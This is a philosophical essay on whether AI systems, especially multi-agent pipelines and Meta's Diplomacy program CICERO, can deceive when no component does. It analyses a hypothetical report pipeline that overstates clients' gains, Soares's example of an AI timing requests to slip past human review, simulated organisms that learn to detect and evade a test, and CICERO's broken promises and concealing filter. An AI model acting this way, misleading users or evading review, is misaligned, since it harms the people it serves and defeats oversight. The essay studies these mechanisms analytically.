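The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Sober was answering, doubted that nature contains facts about which traits are selected for. He argued that such facts would require either a mind that chooses or laws about which traits are fitter, and that evolution has neither. Sober replies that selection for a trait is a causal matter, and that biologists often have good evidence for it, as with pests that have become resistant to DDT. Fodor granted that Sober's toy selects for one property rather than the other because of how it works, and Sober sees no reason why nature should lack such mechanisms.

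The pipeline also has a mechanism, which lies partly in the software and partly in clients' reasons for renewing. Anyone who reads the tuning code can see that it counts renewals, but the company would have to run an experiment to learn why clients renew.

### Rerunning the process

One such experiment is to go back to the original mix of variants, with 10 percent overstating, and tune again with clients who can check the claims. Suppose an independent auditor tells each client what the product earned him before he reads the report. What happens to the advantage of overstated reports then shows what it depended on:

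- If clients now renew after 50 percent of both kinds, the overstating share stays at 10 percent. Overstating spread in the first run because clients believed it, so misleading them was its function.
- If clients still renew after 80 percent of the overstated reports, the share reaches 92 percent again, though the reports fool nobody. Perhaps the overstated reports are also longer and clients like length. Misleading was then a by-product.
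- If the rate for overstated reports falls to 65 percent, the share reaches about 61 percent after ten rounds. Misleading explains some of the original spread, and the other features of those reports explain the rest.

The mixed result would probably be the most common. It is consistent with the functional accounts and with Birch's, since none of them requires misleading to be the only reason a trait spread.

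However, a client who catches a company exaggerating may cancel out of annoyance. If overstated reports did worse than accurate ones in the rerun, their original success could still have come from their length, because annoyance could have outweighed that advantage in the rerun. To check, the company could run the tuning a third time with ordinary clients, keeping the length and tone of the overstated reports and correcting only the figures. Length or tone was responsible if these corrected reports won 80 percent of renewals, and the false figures were responsible if they won 50 percent.

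Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a meter long. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson shortened the tails of some males and glued the trimmings onto others, and the males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. Soubki and colleagues use the bird to illustrate a trait that correlates with fitness without causing it, since a glued-on tail would not bring more surviving descendants. But Andersson's experiment suggests that longer tails do cause more mating by attracting females, because only the tails had been changed.

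Someone could accept all these results and still deny that misleading is the function. Clients renew because they think the product has earned them a lot, and they would also renew if it had. On this view, the tuning selected for making the benefit look large, and the falsity of the claim played no part. The same could be said of the firefly, since a male would also come down to a flash from a real mate. But the trait that spread was overstating, and an overstated report can make the benefit look larger than an accurate one would only by giving a false impression. Making the benefit look large and misleading clients therefore seem to be two descriptions of the same process.

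Philosophers have argued about a similar choice of descriptions in biology. Some use Sober's distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" to decide which of several descriptions gives a trait's true function. Goode and Griffiths object that descriptions at different levels needn't exclude one another. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that Goode and Griffiths misapply Sober's analysis, and that the argument they attack misuses it in a different way.

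### Functions in a trained network

In the renewal example, the language model never changes. The company copies competing prompts whole and drops the ones that do badly, so the prompts can have functions even under Millikan's theory, which requires copying. It is harder to say whether training can give functions to a neural network, because each update slightly adjusts the numbers inside a single model.

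Coelho Mollo and Millière face this problem when they ask how a language model's internal states could be about anything. Many theories of meaning require that the states have functions, which come from selection or learning. They note that hardly anyone denies that these models learn, but it is less clear that they undergo selection. They reply that engineers select among designs at least as much as the makers of other artifacts do, and that on some prominent theories, including Nicholas Shea's, learning alone can give states functions.

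Garson's theory has a more specific requirement, a population whose members compete. A model's possible answers to a prompt compete because their probabilities must add up to 1, so making one more likely leaves less probability for the others. The network's parameters don't compete in this way, since an update can change them all and increasing one doesn't require decreasing another. So reinforcement learning seems able to give a function to a model's habit of answering in a certain way, but it is much less clear that it gives one to any particular part of the network.

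Soubki and colleagues also tracked internal features, which are patterns in a network's activity, while training a model on arithmetic word problems. They adjusted only the layers after the twelfth and measured the features at the twelfth. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became stronger over the first few updates. Training hadn't changed the twelfth layer or any layer before it, so these features became stronger because the model had become more likely to write the kind of answers that produce them. The experiment is therefore evidence of selection among answers rather than among the network's parts.

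The fact that the Price equation, which describes selection, fits a process doesn't show that the products of that process have functions. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that the equation leads to a general form that also covers the standard methods for training neural networks, even when they update one set of numbers and there is no population. The same form covers Newton's method, a procedure for finding the highest point of a curve, and it would be odd to say that the point it finds has a function. Frank describes the equation as a notation for dividing up change, one that assumes nothing about how the change comes about.

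### Whether one training run is history enough

The firefly's flash evolved over many generations, while a model may acquire its behavior in one training run of a few weeks. Artiga and Paternotte set no minimum length for the history behind a function, and they think a trait can reach a certain frequency quite quickly in the right setting.

The number of rounds of selection seems to matter more than the length of time. Soubki and colleagues needed only 100 updates, on 1,600 questions in all, to get a model that followed almost every wrong hint. The renewal example suggests how to measure selection's contribution. Without selection, 10 percent of the variants would overstate in every round. After one round of selection the share is 15 percent, so about a third of the overstating variants are there because of selection. The share is 81 percent after five rounds and 89 percent after ten. The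 function appears gradually, but by the fifth round it would be hard to explain why most reports overstate without mentioning that overstating wins renewals.

A more serious problem with a single run is luck. Suppose overstated and accurate reports each win renewals 50 percent of the time. A company sends each kind to 20 clients and keeps whichever does better. The overstated kind will come out ahead about 44 percent of the time. If the company then uses it for years, the reports will regularly mislead clients, but misleading will not be their function, because it didn't help them win. To detect this, the company could repeat the test several times with new clients. Overstating should win nearly every time if it has a real advantage and the groups are large enough.

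### When the designer wanted accurate reports

The person who wrote the writer agent's first instructions presumably wanted clients to learn how the product had done. If that intention gives the reports their function, their function is to inform, and a report that overstates the product's performance is defective. But selection also gives functions, and in the renewal example the function it gives is to mislead. Artiga and Paternotte recognize both sources of function but have no rule for deciding between them when they conflict.

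The two functions may not conflict, because they belong to different things. The company's reports exist because somebody wanted to inform clients. Most of them contain overstated figures because overstatement won renewals, though nobody designed it that way. The capuchins' alarm call and their habit of misusing it differ in the same way. Functions can also change, as with Artiga and Paternotte's example of feathers, which first regulated body temperature and later served for flight. If the company forgot why it had started sending reports and kept them only for the renewals, the intention to inform would explain less and less about them.

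Whether the result counts as specification gaming depends on what the company wanted from the tuning. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the term for a system that finds an unexpected way to raise its score, meeting its instructions but violating their purpose. They class it among the risks that arise despite good human intentions. The term fits if the company wanted satisfied clients and used renewals as a convenient measure of satisfaction. It does not fit if the company only ever wanted renewals, because the company then got what it asked for, even if it never thought about how.

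The same conflict arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives a model the function of producing true statements, because raters are told to value truthfulness and the rewards therefore depend partly on how the world is. But the rewards depend on the world only through the raters, so where raters can't tell whether an answer is true, training rewards answers that seem true. That still doesn't make misleading the function, since true answers often seem true as well. Misleading would be the function only if false answers earned higher rewards than true ones because raters believed them, perhaps because the raters shared a misconception.

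Frequent falsehoods wouldn't show whether optimization had made misleading a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal's state can have the function of representing a predator and still be wrong most of the time, because fleeing needlessly does little harm compared with missing a predator, which may be fatal. A better test would be to repeat the training with raters who can see the correct answers. If the false answers lost their advantage, that advantage had come from the raters' mistakes.

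Harris makes a similar point with his model of self-designing systems. If a system's success is the sum of its real ability and its ability to deceive its human evaluators, selection will increase both. Tuning on renewals could likewise make the pipeline's reports clearer and more useful while also making them less accurate, so a client who noticed the improvement would have no reason for suspicion. Harris suggests replacing human judgment with purely objective criteria. For the pipeline, that would mean scoring each report by how close it came to the client's true benefit. The company would then have to find out the true benefit, which neither it nor the client has had to do until now.

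## How the whole can mislead when no part does

Tuning the analyst pipeline on renewals could give its reports the function of misleading clients. Yet an engineer who examined each component separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. The selector may pick the luckiest of several honest estimates. Agents working in sequence may drop the qualifications from each other's findings. Or the system may arrive at a deceptive plan through steps that are harmless on their own.

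### The highest of ten honest estimates

Suppose the product brings a client no benefit. Ten analysts each estimate the benefit, and each is right on average. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The selector scores each estimate by predicting how likely the client is to renew after reading it. After many rounds of tuning, the highest estimate always gets the highest score, so the selector forwards that one.

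The highest of ten estimates is below some value x only if all ten are. If Φ(x) is the probability that a single estimate is below x, then

P(highest ≤ x) = Φ(x)¹⁰

For x = 0, Φ(x) is one half, so the highest estimate is below zero in only one of every 1,024 reports on average. Its mean, computed numerically from the formula, is 1.54. The product is worthless, but the client typically reads that it has earned him about a point and a half. If he knows nothing else about the product and treats this as an ordinary estimate, he should be 94 percent sure that it has helped him.

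| Number of analysts | Average of the highest estimate | Standard deviation of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 |

A company that added analysts to make its reports more reliable would make them worse. More accurate analysts would help, because the excess is proportional to their errors. Training the analysts to be less biased would not help, because they are already unbiased.

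Each analyst has only the client's records and its own estimate. The selector has ten numbers and a score for each, but nothing that amounts to a belief about the product, and it passes only the chosen number to the writer agent. The report may be literally true, since one analysis did find a benefit of 1.5 percent. The client is misled only if they take that number for an ordinary estimate.

An audit of the analysts would not reveal the problem, since each analyst's estimates average zero over many clients. But the estimates that reach clients average 1.54, because the selector forwards only the highest estimate for each client.

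### Correcting for the choice

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Someone who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated projects are more likely to be picked. Economists describe a similar effect, the winner's curse, in auctions where all the bidders are estimating the same thing, such as the amount of oil under a piece of seabed. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. The winner's curse is closer to what happens in the pipeline, where all ten analysts are estimating one quantity.

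People who choose projects or bid for oil suffer the disappointment themselves, so they have a reason to learn about the curse and allow for it. In the pipeline, the client suffers the disappointment from the selector's choices. If an engineer built a correction into the selector, the figures would fall, renewals would probably fall too, and further tuning would tend to remove the correction.

The chosen figure still contains a good deal of information, and a client who knew the selection rule could correct for its bias. If the true benefit is b, the highest estimate averages b + 1.54, so he only has to subtract 1.54. The result is right on average and has a standard deviation of 0.59. That makes it more accurate than a single analyst's report but less accurate than the average of all ten, which has a standard deviation of 0.32.

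A client who applies ordinary skepticism can still be too optimistic. Suppose he knows that the benefits of such products average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. By Bayes's rule, he should halve any ordinary estimate. Halving this one gives 0.77 points, which is still too high.

The client is unlikely to have the facts he needs to make the exact correction. If he thinks there were three analysts instead of ten, he will subtract 0.85, and his figure will still be 0.69 too high on average. If the analysts all work from the same incomplete records, their errors will partly coincide. When half the variance of each error is common to all ten, the highest estimate is only 1.09 too high on average, and subtracting 1.54 would make the product look worse than it is. He also needs to know the selector's rule, and if that rule emerged from tuning, the company may not know it either.

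### Qualifications lost between tasks

A system can also mislead without choosing among rival answers. Suppose the company replaces the ten analysts with a sequence of agents that each do a narrow job:

- A records agent collects the client's monthly revenue. Three months are missing, so it fills them in with the average of the others and notes this in a log.
- An analyst finds that revenue has been 4 percent higher since the client subscribed. It adds that the client opened a second shop in the same period, which may explain much of the increase.
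- A summarizer, which has to condense thousands of analyses, reduces this one to "revenue since start: +4%".
- A writer puts the figure into a report with the standard heading "Your results with our product".

The records agent has information about the missing months but not about how anyone will use the figures. The analyst has information about the second shop and reasonably expects anyone who uses its notes to read them. The writer has a number and a heading. The text gets shorter at each handoff, and each agent treats what it receives as complete, so the agent that addresses the client never receives any information about the second shop. Every sentence in the report is true, but the client concludes that the product raised his revenue by 4 percent.

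A report can mislead even if each agent is fairly careful. Suppose an agent keeps each qualification 80 percent of the time when it rewrites the material. A qualification added by the records agent is then rewritten by the analyst, the summarizer and the writer, so it reaches the client about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If a report depended on three such qualifications, and they dropped out independently, all three would reach the client only 13 percent of the time.

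A claim nearly always sounds more certain without its qualifications, so losses of this kind don't cancel out as random errors in a figure might. But the claim doesn't always sound more favorable. If the analyst had noted that the missing months were probably good ones, losing that note would make the report too gloomy. Before any tuning, then, the sequence of agents misleads people because it works badly, like the shop scale that reads heavy.

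Tuning could change this by making the agents treat favorable and unfavorable qualifications differently. Suppose the company tries many wordings of the agents' instructions and keeps those followed by more renewals. Under the resulting instructions, each agent keeps a favorable qualification 90 percent of the time and an unfavorable one 60 percent of the time. After three rewrites, 73 percent of the favorable qualifications remain but only 22 percent of the unfavorable ones. An engineer who inspected one agent might attribute the difference to its judgment about what was worth repeating. Each agent now has a slight tilt, but none needs any aim beyond being brief and relevant. Whether dropping unfavorable qualifications has become a function of the instructions depends on whether the instructions would still win renewals from clients who knew the truth.

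Knowing how the system works would help the client less here than it does with the highest of ten estimates. He could lower his confidence in all such reports, and his beliefs might then be about right on average. But he could not tell from the 4 percent figure that his second shop was the problem, because the figure would be the same whichever qualification was missing.

Giving the writer the log and the analyst's notes would probably improve the reports, but it would also change how we should describe the remaining failures. A writer that leaves out the note about the second shop can be representing the client's mistake only if it received the note. The same issue arises with CICERO, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, because one of its components plans moves and another writes the messages to other players.

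### Harmless thoughts that combine into deception

Nate Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, makes an argument about the parts of a single AI's thinking. Soares, an AI safety researcher, is answering colleagues who hope to make an AI honest by penalizing it for deception during training. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can sometimes achieve its objectives better by deceiving the people who operate it. When this is so, it is a fact about the world and not a property of any of the AI's thoughts.
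2. Engineers are trying to build AI that is good at exploiting useful facts in general.
3. Training can make the AI abandon lines of thought that are recognizably about deceiving someone.
4. Training can't remove general techniques, such as simplifying a problem or translating it into a form that is easier to solve, without crippling the AI.
5. The AI can combine these techniques in new ways that get it the benefits of deception, though none of them looks deceptive in isolation.

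In his example, which he admits is fanciful, people review an AI's instructions before a laboratory carries them out. Training has stopped the AI from thinking about how to avoid review, but it can still notice that long instructions cause delays, treat the delays as an abstract search problem, and find that it should wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen short requests first.

The parts here are techniques of thought. The search technique works on a diagram of points and connections, as it would for a strategy game. The diagram includes the operators and how carefully they check things, but only as points and numbers, which don't trigger the AI's learned aversion to deception. Translating the problem into the diagram and back produces the misleading result, though neither the translation nor the search is objectionable in itself.

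Soares also thinks that such a change could come suddenly. Training adjusts an AI gradually, but the AI could develop its techniques on harmless problems and apply them to deception only once they are powerful. If he is right, honest behavior in a weak AI is poor evidence about what a stronger one will do. He sees two possible solutions. One is to build an AI with objectives that deception would not actually serve. The other is to ensure that it never combines its thoughts in this way, which he thinks would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than people who propose simple penalties expect.

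Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center said that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly plan to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than simply penalizing deceptive behavior. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalties might be enough, and that shallow training in honest reporting would have a similar weakness.

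Xu also thought that the AI in the example fails to understand the consequences of its actions. Soares disagreed, saying that the difficulty is making an AI care about reporting its reasoning, which it may understand perfectly well. Xu seems to be right about the example. The AI there can't think about review, so it can't recognize that its schedule gets around the reviewers. An AI that wanted to avoid misleading people might stop if it recognized this, but if it still couldn't, the problem would be a lack of understanding.

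Xu's remaining question was why an AI blocked from deceptive thoughts would use something as elaborate as a search over a diagram when more mundane ways around the block should be easier to find. Soares accepted this as a fair question. It matters in practice because developers would presumably notice mundane evasions sooner and could learn from them. A later reviewer called the essay a substantial influence but wanted someone to develop the idea with less reliance on stories. The essay makes it plausible that harmless techniques could combine into deception, but it does not estimate how likely this is.

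### From one mind to many agents

Grey and Segerie restate Soares's idea in a form that sounds much more like the pipeline. They say that optimization pressure can produce deceptive behavior even if nobody designed any component to deceive, as when a system learns from approval ratings to tell people what they want to hear. Reward selects that behavior, whereas the AI in Soares's example finds its plan by reasoning about a situation that never came up in training. Grey and Segerie also say that the system's goals might be perfectly aligned with ours. But Soares assumes that deceiving people serves the AI's objectives, and one of his solutions is to make that assumption false. We therefore can't assume that his essay already makes the case for composite systems.

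Part of his argument does carry over. In the pipeline, too, misleading clients brings renewals, whether or not any component represents that fact. Engineers also have good reason to want what the components do, such as choosing among drafts and shortening long documents. A monitor that checked each agent's messages for lies would find only sincere estimates.

A group of agents may have no part that searches for a way around an obstacle. The AI in the example notices a difficulty and tries one technique after another until something works, but the analysts, the selector and the writer don't do this. If the company added a coordinating agent that assigned tasks and revised its plan after each failure, Soares's argument would apply to the coordinator, and the other agents would be more or less its tools. Without a coordinator, the only search is the tuning, which is slow and can find only arrangements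 that the company tries out, but requires no thinking.

A search process can get past a check without any thought. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation he measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and pause their replication there. When he made the test harder to recognize, they began speeding up at random, so some got through. A monitor looking for deceptive thoughts could not have caught this, because the organisms had none.

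Soares mentions a case in which an AI decides that a problem is too hard for it and writes another AI to solve it. If the first AI doesn't copy over whatever keeps it from deceiving people, the new one may deceive them, although failing to copy something is not in itself deceptive. Composite systems may run into a milder form of this all the time. An agent that has learned to include qualifications may pass its work to one that has learned to be concise. Passing on the work isn't deceptive, but the second agent may cut the qualifications.

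Teams of agents should be easier to inspect than a single model in one respect, because engineers can read the agents' messages to each other. But they could not tell from any one message that the client has received the highest of ten estimates. They would have to compare all ten with the report.

### Larvae that imitate a bee

In biology, a group can apparently deceive even when none of its members does. Larvae of the blister beetle *Meloe franciscanus* feed on the food that solitary bees store in their nests. Hundreds of newly hatched larvae climb a plant stem and gather at the tip in a clump about the size of a bee. When a male bee tries to mate with the clump, larvae grab hold of him. They move to a female when he mates with one, and she carries them into her nest.

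John Hafernik and Leslie Saul-Gershenz published the first report of parasitic larvae cooperating to mimic a female of their host species in *Nature* in 2000. According to Bush-Pirkle (2000), in *"Spanish Fly" Beetles Use Sex and Subterfuge to Infiltrate Bee's Nests*, they observed 22 clumps of larvae and saw bees hover within a few centimeters on 98 occasions and land on nine.

No single larva looks like a bee, but the larvae are an imperfect parallel to the analysts because the males don't seem to respond to the clump's shape. If they did, the false appearance would exist only at the level of the group, as it does with the analysts. When Hafernik and Saul-Gershenz placed fake clumps near real ones, the males ignored the fakes. They hovered over groups of live larvae, or tried to land on them, even before the larvae had formed a bee-like mass. *Phoretic nest parasites use sexual deception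 to obtain transport* (Saul-Gershenz and Millar, 2006) later showed that the larvae produce a chemical cue that mimics the female bee's sex pheromone.

Each larva, then, contributes some of the false signal, but its scent alone seems weak. *Sex, Lies, and Grappling Hooks* (Bittel, 2018) explains that the larvae boost their scent by forming a ball. *The floral illusion* (Alam, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clustering likewise gave the flower-scented larvae of a related European beetle a much stronger scent than a solitary larva has, which made them less dependent on real flowers. The study also found that a synthetic version of the scent attracts both bees and larvae, and that it attracts bees without any larvae present. A larva that moves toward the scent will therefore help to build the lure without needing to represent a flower or a bee.

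Saul-Gershenz and Millar conclude that the larvae must cooperate to mimic the female's scent and appearance effectively. This fits the evidence, but the larvae cooperate largely by each adding a small amount of the same misleading substance. The equivalent in the pipeline would be ten analysts who each exaggerated a little.

Selection has also acted on the traits of the individual larvae. In *Deceptive signals and behaviors of a cleptoparasitic beetle show local adaptation*, Saul-Gershenz, Millar and colleagues (2018) compared beetle populations that exploit two different species of bee, and found that male bees preferred the scent of their local larvae. The larvae also perch at the height where local males look for females. Bittel reports that they climb at least 11 inches in the Mojave Desert and never more than 4 on the Oregon coast. When the researchers hatched Oregon eggs in the Mojave,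 the larvae stayed low, and Californian larvae in the Pacific Northwest climbed high, so each larva carries part of the adaptation with it. By contrast, the company's tuning changed only the selector, so an analyst moved from the tuned pipeline to another system would behave just as it did before the tuning.

The larvae also profit from the deception, because those that reach a nest get food. An account of deception based on the sender's gain could treat each larva as a small deceiver, but it wouldn't apply to the analysts, who gain nothing from a renewal.

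Decorator crabs are a better parallel in one respect. They attach pieces of sponge and seaweed to their shells, and predators overlook them. Each piece is real, just as each analyst's estimate is sincere, and the misleading effect depends on how the crab has put the pieces together. But natural selection shaped the crab to do this, so the function of misleading clearly belongs to the crab. The selector has the crab's role in the pipeline, but it may be only a few lines of code, and a tuning process outside it set its rule.

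## A worked case: the Diplomacy program CICERO

The analyst pipeline is invented, so we can stipulate what its components represent. Real systems are harder to judge, and their makers seldom publish enough detail for anyone to try. CICERO, which Meta's researchers built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, is an exception. Its language model is very small by current standards, but its design is public, and people still disagree about whether it deceived the humans it played.

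In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at once. A player can rarely advance without another's support, so everyone makes agreements, but none are binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports on 40 games that CICERO played in an online league. CICERO averaged 25.8 percent of the score, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents.

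### From plan to message

CICERO has a planner, a language model and a set of filters. The planner considers up to 35 possible moves for each player, where a move is a full set of orders for that player's armies and fleets. It predicts the other players' moves by assuming that they act partly as people usually do after conversations like those in the current game and partly in their own interest. It then picks the move for CICERO that should do best against those predictions.

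The language model writes messages based on the board, the conversations so far, and what Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, which consists of CICERO's planned move and a move for the partner to make. The planner picks whichever of the partner's plausible moves is best for CICERO.

The language model learned to write from about 12.9 million messages that people had sent in earlier games. The researchers had to label each message with an intent, but the moves of players who lied would not match their words. They therefore trained a separate model to infer moves from conversations, leaving out the 5 percent of turns that looked most dishonest, measured by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn. This model labeled every message with the moves that its wording suggested. The language model thus learned to write messages that fit the moves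 it receives, and its messages are mostly honest because the planner gives it CICERO's real plan.

The filters then discard some of what it writes. Sixteen classifiers catch nonsense. Another filter removes messages that make CICERO's planned move look less likely, which tends to remove messages that contradict the plan. The value filter removes messages that would cost CICERO points, because a program that writes from its real plan may tell its victim about an attack. It works as follows:

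1. The language model writes eight candidate messages.
2. For each one, the program predicts how the recipient would move after reading it.
3. It calculates CICERO's expected score if CICERO makes its planned move against that response.
4. If the best and worst candidates differ enough, it discards the three worst and picks at random from the rest.

The researchers set the threshold so that the value filter would act about 15 percent of the time.

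### A promise that stops being true

In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, CICERO plays France and is stuck fighting England. It proposes a truce, and England offers to take its fleet out of the English Channel if France withdraws to the North Atlantic. The planner predicts that England will probably keep its word, and plans to withdraw as agreed. If England instead gives a hostile answer to the proposal, the planner attacks Edinburgh.

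This example is invented but fits the published design. CICERO, playing France, plans to withdraw its fleet. Its language model receives that plan and generates a message telling England that the French fleet is leaving, which accurately describes the plan. Then Germany offers France help against England. The planner recalculates whenever CICERO sends or receives a message, and attacking Edinburgh now has a higher expected value than withdrawing, partly because the planner still predicts that the English fleet will leave the Channel.

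The promise does count for something in this calculation. The planner chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

where u(a) is CICERO's expected share of the final score and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person would make that move after the same conversations. Suppose the truce makes withdrawing ten times as likely as attacking. Withdrawing then has an advantage of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. The planner will therefore break the promise if the attack adds more than 0.7 percentage points to CICERO's expected share, which for an average player is 14.3 percent.

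At the end of the turn, CICERO submits its latest plan. Bakhtin and colleagues describe no component that checks earlier messages against the new plan and corrects them. If CICERO writes to England again, the language model will be given the plan to attack, but the value filter will tend to discard any message that reveals it. England may get a friendly remark about Russia, or no message at all, before it moves its fleet.

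CICERO's promises about later turns are even less connected to its planning. For those turns, the language model receives a prediction of what a human player would do instead of a planned move. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this saved time and that the future was too uncertain for planning to matter much. The predictions also stop at the next turn in which units move, so a pact to keep the peace for several years isn't based on any plan.

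### What Meta claimed and what the games show

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues quote a member of the team who went further, saying that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. The paper, however, mentions that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Experts judged 93 percent of the language model's unfiltered messages, written for 126 situations, to be consistent with the plan. In a small test, the filter for contradictions caught 65 percent of them.

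Park and colleagues searched the game records and found several messages that look much worse:

- As France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, it reported to Germany that they were ready to attack.
- It agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
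- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After an outage of ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

A changed plan could explain the demilitarized zone case, as in the truce example. The claim about a girlfriend probably came from imitation, since Bakhtin and colleagues say the language model tended to make up details of a personal life because players in the training data often discussed theirs. The explanation to Russia is poor evidence of a motive because the language model receives the planned moves but not the planner's reasons for them.

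The North Sea case is the most serious. Park and colleagues call it premeditated, since CICERO had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. But the design allows other explanations. In the fast league games, a separate machine handled the conversation with each player, working independently with slightly outdated information about the other conversations. The machine writing to England may have had a different plan from the one writing to Germany. The promise may have concerned a later turn, or it may have contradicted the plan and the filters missed the contradiction. Park and colleagues publish the messages but not the intents behind them, so we can't tell which happened.

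A few striking messages can't show how often CICERO misled people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports 24 games between CICERO and people who knew that a program was playing. CICERO won 20 of them. The researchers trained a program to extract the moves that players committed to in their messages, then compared these with the moves the players made.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
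|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

CICERO broke fewer detected commitments than people did, but the detector was unreliable. When experts checked a sample, only 20 of the 39 messages the detector had flagged were real cases, and it had missed eight others. It also cannot recognize lies about alliances, so it might well have missed the agreements that Park and colleagues found. The figures support the claim that CICERO usually did what it had just said it would do, but they don't measure how often it left people with false expectations.

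The human players, however, marked 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of other people's. They were bad at spotting lies, though. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies.

### Whether any component represented the betrayal

Some people argue that CICERO never lied about its intentions, because it sincerely reported its plan and attacked only after the plan changed. On this view, even perfect tools for inspecting the program would find no deception in it, because a program can mislead people just by wrongly predicting its own behavior. Others answer that no competent planner attacks an ally without first considering it, and that inspection would show CICERO comparing the attack with the honest move and choosing the better one.

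The word "never" is too strong, since some messages contradicted the plan. Otherwise both sides have a point, but about different things. The planner represents that attacking Edinburgh is worth more than withdrawing. A version of CICERO that never exchanged a message would represent this too, because it is a fact about the board. A component would represent the deception only if it had, and used, a state that stands for England's mistaken belief about France.

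The planner comes fairly close to this. To predict England's move, it first uses their conversation to estimate how both England and CICERO are likely to play. Its estimate of CICERO's own move works much like England's expectation of France, and after the truce it would favor withdrawing. The planner then chooses CICERO's actual move in a separate step, so it can represent the expected withdrawal while planning an attack. But no step compares the two and detects that England is mistaken. The τ(a) term lowers the value of a move that doesn't fit the conversation, but it does the same to any unusual move, including one that nobody has discussed, so it doesn't make this comparison.

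The value filter has a stronger claim because it deals with the effects of messages. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites CICERO as a program that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. That is hard to reconcile with the filter, which predicts the opponent's response to each of eight messages and assumes that the opponent doesn't know which move CICERO has chosen. So the filter represents how an uninformed England would respond, and uses this to decide which messages to discard. But it predicts moves, not beliefs, and would give a reassuring falsehood and a harmless change of subject the same score if England responded to both in the same way.

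### Payoff, function and intention

A broken promise of this kind counts as deceptive on the simplest payoff accounts, because England withdraws its fleet, which would be sensible if France were withdrawing too, and CICERO gains from it. It is less clear how much misleading messages contributed to CICERO's overall results. In simulated games that Bakhtin and colleagues ran against six programs that imitated human players, CICERO averaged 32.0 percent of the score, and a version without intents or filters averaged 35.5 percent. In 180 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran among copies of CICERO, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers, within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These opponents were all programs, and people may respond differently, but Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped CICERO win the North Sea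 game by a wide margin remains unproven.

On the functional accounts, the question is whether anything in CICERO was there because it misled people. The main training processes don't seem to have worked that way:

- The language model learned to predict human messages. Nobody rewarded it for what its messages achieved.
- The planner learned the value of positions by playing against itself, but in those games it exchanged no messages, so this training could not favor misleading ones.
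- The use of human predictions for later turns made CICERO's long-term promises unreliable, but Bakhtin and colleagues adopted it to save time.

Nothing in the published account suggests that CICERO's overly cooperative forecasts of its own behavior survived because they made its messages convincing. CICERO may, however, have copied habits that strong human players had kept because those habits mislead. Its language model learned to imitate highly rated players, who may be good at sounding friendly before an attack. Testing this possibility would require developing the program again with messages from players whose partners could see their plans.

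The value filter, by contrast, selects messages for their predicted effect on the reader. If three of the eight candidates reveal the attack and would hurt CICERO's position the most, the filter removes them. It doesn't create the false promise, but it helps keep England from finding out that the promise no longer holds. Its designers built it to stop such leaks, so concealing plans is one of its functions. That can be enough for deception under Artiga and Paternotte's first definition, but not under their revised one. The filter will also keep a message that actively reassures England if that message scores best, but nobody has published how often this happened. The researchers checked the filter by asking experts which messages were better play, not which were more honest.

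*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also singles out this filter. It classifies CICERO as deceptive because of what the program causes its targets to accept, and credits that standard to Ward and colleagues, whose own definition of deception requires intention. It also says that Meta excluded deceptive training data, but Meta did so only for the model that inferred the moves, not for the language model.

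Ward and colleagues' test for intention gives different results for the promise and the filter. CICERO sent its message about withdrawing to get England to withdraw. The message worked by giving England a belief that matched CICERO's plan at the time, so CICERO did not intend a false belief. Once the plan is to attack, the filter discards warnings because of how England would respond. If England were certain to leave Edinburgh open, all eight messages would score the same and the filter would have no basis for discarding any. By this test, the filter intends England to leave Edinburgh open. Unlike the analyst pipeline's selector, it would adapt at once if England's likely response changed. It is harder to say whether the filter also intends England's ignorance, because it calculates only with moves.

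Bakhtin and colleagues, who built CICERO, deliberately did not tell the league's players that it was in their games, though the website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research. They wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they expected that players who knew would treat it differently. They informed everyone after the experiment ended.

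## What experiments show

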